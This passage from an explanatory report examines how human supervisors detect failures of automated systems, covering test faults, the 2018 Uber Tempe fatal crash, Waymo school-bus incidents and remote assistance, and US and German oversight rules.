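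Participants resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect of a visible failure wore off, detection should return to about that level, so this does not explain a fall to 9%. Chance or the particular tasks may have contributed, since the share of people who resolved a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Writing code is also very different from watching robots, because participants could study one function for as long as they liked, while a supervisor may see a survivor on camera for a few seconds.

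### Threat image projection

Test faults can remind supervisors of failures more regularly than real failures do. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener does not know which images have been altered. If the screener reports the threat, the software displays a message that it was artificial, and the screener checks the bag's image again without it. If the screener lets the bag pass, the software displays a message that the screener missed an artificial threat.

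The software records each result, which gives the airport a detection rate for every screener. False alarms are harder to score because when a screener reports a bag with no artificial threat, staff have to search it before they know whether the report was wrong.

A rising detection rate for artificial threats does not prove that screeners have become better at finding real ones, because they may have learned to recognise the stored images or the traces of editing around them. If every screener receives the tests, the airport also has no untested group to compare them with.

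A laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gives more direct evidence. According to Kunar and colleagues, participants searched for rare targets, and the experimenters inserted runs of trials in which targets were common and participants received accurate feedback. These runs made participants less likely to miss rare targets. The experiment changed target prevalence and feedback together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

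### How test faults change prevalence

If robots make N readings an hour, F of them wrong, and software adds t test faults, the share of failures among the readings the supervisor inspects is

(F + t) ÷ (N + t)

If a supervisor sees 1,000 readings an hour and 20 are real failures, adding 89 test faults an hour would raise the share of readings that are faulty from 2% to 10%. If the robots improved to two real failures an hour, 109 test faults would keep the share at 10%. Test faults can therefore ensure that supervisors still see failures often when real ones become rare.

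The table shows the effect on the ideal observer with a d′ of 2, assuming that test faults look exactly like real failures and that the observer treats the two as equally important and gives misses and false alarms the same weight.

| Test faults an hour | Failures as a share of all readings | Real failures caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4% | 5.5 | 4.6 |
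| 89 | 10% | 9.2 | 17.6 |
| 230 | 20% | 12.5 | 45.3 |

With 89 test faults, the supervisor catches about six more real failures an hour and raises 16 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 2.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss clearly does that much harm in a search for survivors, but an employer could also use instructions or penalties to change how readily supervisors report failures. Test faults may also keep people from lapsing in attention or skipping readings, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

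They also add work, because the supervisor has to inspect 89 more readings and would report about 41 of them. Those reports take little time if the screen immediately reveals that they are test faults. But the real catches and false alarms still rise from five to 27 an hour, and resolving them at 15 seconds each takes almost seven minutes instead of just over one.

### Test faults on a live robot

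A baggage screener can hold a bag and check it again, but the supervisor of a moving robot may have to respond immediately. If software draws a false obstacle on the video and the supervisor stops the robot, the stop was needless, and in a driverless car sudden braking could be dangerous. The supervisor might also miss a real failure on another robot while responding to the test.

One way to reduce the danger is to change only what the supervisor sees. If the robot has correctly labelled a person, the interface could display the label "clothes" while the robot continues to use the correct one. The interface would then intercept the supervisor's correction, reveal the test and restore the true label. It should always pass an emergency stop to the robot, however, because a supervisor who noticed a test might press the stop for a different, real reason.

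Test faults may be easier to catch than real failures, because software can hide or relabel only objects that the robot has already recognised, and these are likely to be clearer than the ones it misses. A supervisor could catch 90% of the test faults but far fewer of the real failures. Designers could make harder tests from recordings of past failures, but supervisors might learn to recognise the recordings. Either way, the tests cover only the kinds of failure that the designers have thought of.

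### Failures that nobody discovers

Feedback on misses, like pay deductions for them, requires somebody to discover them. In normal operation, a missed silent failure is discovered only when it causes harm or an audit finds it. A display could report that the supervisor correctly rejected 10 labels, but not that the supervisor and the robot both overlooked a survivor. A score based only on known failures would overstate the supervisor's performance and might reassure a supervisor who is missing many failures.

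Audits provide some of the missing information, but slowly. If a supervisor misses 10 failures an hour and an auditor rechecks one reading in 20 at random, the auditor will find one miss every two hours on average. By then, the supervisor may not remember the image. The auditor can also overlook the same failures, particularly when working from the same camera images.

Test faults allow an estimate of the number of missed failures:

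estimated real failures = real failures caught ÷ share of test faults caught

Suppose a supervisor catches 60% of the test faults and six real failures in an hour. The estimate is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 real failures, of which four went unnoticed. But if real failures are harder to see and the supervisor catches only 30% of them, there were 20 and the supervisor missed 14. The estimate is accurate only if the supervisor catches test faults and real failures at similar rates, and it cannot show which readings were wrong.

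Supervisors can also assess themselves, which requires no record of the robot's errors. Robison and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's performance declined less when they periodically judged it themselves, much as it did with objective feedback. But such judgements are a poor substitute for a detection rate, because Dissanayake's participants were confident about code with unresolved defects. Their ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed one. An employer could recheck a supervisor's work after an unusually low rating, although 3.49 is above the middle of the scale.

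## Accident investigations and records from driverless fleets

Supervisors of deployed vehicles work in real traffic, often for months, and their mistakes can be fatal. The most detailed accounts of such mistakes come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test operator behind the wheel was looking away when her car's software failed to identify a pedestrian correctly. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer to a driverless car's query about a school bus.

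### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 45 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. A 44-year-old operator sat in the driver's seat, instructed to watch the road and the software and to take over in an emergency.

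Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her from then on but never labelled her as a pedestrian. The table summarises the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
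| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

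Each time the object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path, and so kept losing the evidence that it was moving steadily towards the car's lane. The software treated every unknown object as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. It also did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

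The software gave the operator no sign of the failure for nearly all of the 5.6 seconds. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that a collision was imminent and began what Uber called action suppression, which delayed emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and left time for the operator to take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

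After that second, the software could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, too late for anyone to respond.

The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking might have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors,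 so the real systems might have done worse.

### The operator's attention

A camera inside the car recorded where the operator looked. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed one lap later. Her streaming account played a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information from Uber's software, but the tablet recorded no input from her around the time of the crash.

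In about the last three minutes before impact, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of these looks lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final look began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected the pedestrian, and ended about 1 second before impact. The car travelled roughly 330 feet during that look.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Video from the car shows the pedestrian only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was much better than the video suggests. A rough calculation supports the NTSB's conclusion. With the braking force the police considered possible on that road, a car at 45 mph needs about 75 feet to stop, and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds about 100 feet. An operator who recognised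 the danger three seconds before impact could therefore have stopped in time.

A supervisor can look away this often for a long time without learning that it is dangerous. Suppose an operator has three seconds to notice a hazard, and any look at the road in that time is enough. In the last three minutes of the trip, at most 15% of such three-second periods fell entirely within one of the operator's long looks at the console. She would have had a chance to see most hazards, and a trip without hazards would not have shown her the danger. She had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

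Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. A colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for the operator to watch television, even though the second person had not always watched the road. Watching in pairs had also worked well in the Fort Bliss experiments.

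Uber banned phone use and had video to enforce the ban, but managers rarely looked at it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation, so these 18 cases are weak evidence of how common phone use was. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

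The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Other factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This interpretation is reasonable, but the camera shows only where the operator looked, and people also watch programmes out of boredom or habit.

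After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, began to monitor operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems on during tests.

### The school bus in Austin

Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, one of its cars was driving without passengers in Austin when it approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms. Texas law requires traffic to stop in this situation.

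According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. When the NTSB published these findings on 3 March 2026, it had not yet determined a probable cause.

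The human failure in Austin differed from the one in Tempe. The Tempe operator had to notice by herself that something was wrong, during a drive in which nothing prompted her to look. In Austin, the car had already stopped and flagged a specific uncertainty to an agent. The agent had to judge one scene, without searching for a rare failure or choosing which of several feeds to watch, and judged it wrongly. Shorter shifts or more frequent test faults might help if the agent was tired or inattentive, but the preliminary findings contain no sign of either.

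The preliminary findings don't explain the agent's answer. The agent may have had a poor picture, looked at the wrong part of it or pressed the wrong button. The question could also have contributed, because it combined two questions in one. Someone who recognised the bus but could not see its lights might answer "No" when "I can't tell" would be more accurate. Traffic moving past the bus might also have led the agent to think its signals were off.

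Signal detection theory still applies, but the numbers are very different from those in a long watch. A car is likely to ask such a question mainly when the answer is in doubt. Suppose that the signals are on in half of these cases, and that wrongly driving past a bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason. The formula from the first section then gives

threshold = (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (1 ÷ 100) = 0.01

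The agent should therefore answer "No" only if the picture is at least 100 times more probable with the signals off than with them on. A person who picks the more likely answer will say "No" far too often. An interface could help by explaining that a needless wait does little harm, or by requiring a second agent to confirm any answer that lets the car pass. If each agent wrongly says "No" to 2% of active buses and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one active bus in 2,500. The second agent will help much less if both see the same blurred picture.

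All seven companies in a Senate inquiry said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants, but *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A car can refuse an instruction to drive into an obstacle that its sensors clearly detect, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question that it could not settle itself. In Austin, the car was legally correct to stop and wait at first, and the human's answer made the outcome worse.

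### The other school-bus incidents

The January case was one of many in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, but remote staff are not necessarily to blame for the others. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. Waymo had already identified a software cause. In the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company stated that cars that were stopping or had stopped for a bus could set off again while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

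The fault came from a feature meant to keep Waymo cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to a passage of the recall report quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a waiting car could calculate that it was blocking the bus and then drive on to clear the way. Such a car may have recognised the bus and its signals correctly, in which case the error was in deciding what to do. The passage does not mention any human advice.

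Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is also meant to establish what caused the later incidents, which may involve the original fault, a new one, wrong answers from remote staff or a mixture of these.

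Waymo responded that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging if true, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most known cases come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a car pass a bus. An absence of reports from a city without cameras is therefore only weak evidence that no violations occurred there.

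Waymo's broader claims are also hard to check. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer said that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that the cars performed better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, roughly estimated that the cars violated school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as people. Settling the disagreement would require counts of how often Waymo's cars and human drivers met a bus with its signals on, in places where cameras recorded both. Waymo's thousands of encounters may include many in which the bus was just driving along.

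### What fleets disclose about remote staff

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. His office's report gives no error rate for the staff's answers, so readers cannot tell from it whether the wrong answer in Austin was unusual.

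Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, although some of the vehicles will be parked or charging at any moment. The agents cannot watch every car continuously. One person looking at 43 camera feeds for 4 seconds each would need almost three minutes to see them all. A car that misreads a scene with high confidence and carries on will therefore usually do so without a human check.

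The staffing figures are not enough to show how often cars request help. Having seventy agents on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week, during which the fleet drives more than four million miles. If agents spend half their time answering requests and each request takes 30 seconds, they handle about 700,000 a week, or one for every 6 miles of driving. If each request takes three minutes, they handle one for every 34 miles. Both rates, and many others, are consistent with the published figures.

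About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. Those agents need a local driving licence but not a US one, which Markey's office considers a serious risk because traffic rules differ between countries. The concern is reasonable, but the Austin case is poor evidence for it because the agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan. The NTSB did not specify in its preliminary findings what licence that person held.

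Waymo says it checks agents' driving and criminal records, tests them for drugs and colour blindness, and assesses their spatial recognition. The colour test is relevant because the job involves flashing red lights, and spatial ability helped participants in the RoboLeader experiments. But these tests do not measure how often an agent will misjudge a real scene. A more direct test would give agents recorded scenes with known answers, including buses with their lights partly hidden, and report both misses and false alarms.

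Most remote staff only advise the vehicle, but Tesla's can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Waymo told Markey some of its US staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but had done so only in training. Remote staff may also respond to crashes. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, a remote worker in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to another set of preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The account covers help given after the collision, so it adds no evidence on how well remote staff catch perception failures.

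The companies gave more information about delays on the connection between vehicle and person. The table shows the figures from the report by Markey's office, in milliseconds for one-way transmission. A dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to person, 80 back | – |
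| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Tesla | – | – |
| Waymo | 150 for US staff, 250 for overseas staff | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study has found a comparable limit for remote assistance. At 45 mph, a car travels 33 feet in half a second, which matters greatly to someone steering it, but a stopped car waiting for an answer can easily tolerate the same delay as long as the scene does not change. Markey's office asks whether the Austin agent received outdated information. If the bus had its signals on the whole time, a delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the agent's answer, although a frozen or badly compressed picture might.

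### Failures without a count of successes

Accident investigations cannot give a detection rate, because they describe misses in detail but do not count the failures that operators caught. Missed failures are much more likely than caught ones to cause crashes, and crashes prompt the investigations. The Tempe investigation explains how one fatal miss happened, but the detection rate would be 99% if operators had caught 99 similar failures and 50% if they had caught only one.

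Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash in March 2018, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while the software was driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. A list like this would not include crashes that operators prevented by taking over. Operators could press an icon marked "Critical" on a tablet after taking over in a dangerous situation, which might have supplied some of the missing information. But even a complete set of these records would include only the dangers that operators noticed and would omit silent failures that did no harm.

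The error rate of remote assistance agents can't be calculated because the number of questions they answered is missing. One wrong answer about a school bus would mean an error rate of 5% if agents had answered 20 such questions, but 0.01% if they had answered 10,000. The number of wrong answers can't be inferred from the number of violations either, since cars also passed buses because of faulty software. Needless waiting is even harder to count. If an agent says that a bus's signals are on when they are off, the car stays where it is, and nobody is likely to file a report with a regulator.

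Waymo could measure the error rate for this type of question by matching its records with video from school bus cameras, which shows whether the stop arms were out regardless of what the car or the agent perceived. This check would cover both wrong answers that let a car pass and wrong answers that kept it waiting. It would miss cases in which a car failed to recognise a bus and sent no question, unless the bus cameras recorded the car driving past.

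When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. Based on this mileage and its discussions with Waymo, it judged that similar incidents had probably occurred before. Mileage is useful for estimating crashes per mile, but judging a supervisor's performance requires knowing how many failures or questions came up.

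### Rules in the United States and Germany

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Companies decide how much delay they will accept, where staff work and what licence they need. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation. NHTSA can act when a vehicle has a safety defect, and its investigations can lead to recalls. Recalls work better for software faults, which a company can correct across its fleet, than for a person's mistaken judgement.

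After investigating the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing automated vehicles on public roads to submit a safety assessment. It also recommended that NHTSA check whether each company had adequate plans for monitoring operators' attention. Koopman cites a 2021 list in which the NTSB rated the responses to both recommendations unacceptable. Without federal rules, some states had written their own testing requirements, but Arizona had no application process focused on safety at the time of the crash and still had none when the NTSB issued its report.

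Germany's 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act permits driverless vehicles in approved areas, provided that a person called the technical supervisor can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle cannot continue on its own, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must reject it and bring itself to a safe stop. A 2022 regulation sets out the qualifications a supervisor needs.

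The German Act legally requires a car to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre, which the American companies offer only as an assurance. This requirement might not have changed the outcome in Austin, because a car that cannot tell whether a bus's signals are on may also be unable to tell that passing is dangerous. The German rules make it clearer who is responsible for the decision and what information that person must receive. However, the Act does not require the supervisor to watch continuously, so a silent failure can go unnoticed in Germany too. It also sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor and no minimum share of failures that supervisors must catch.
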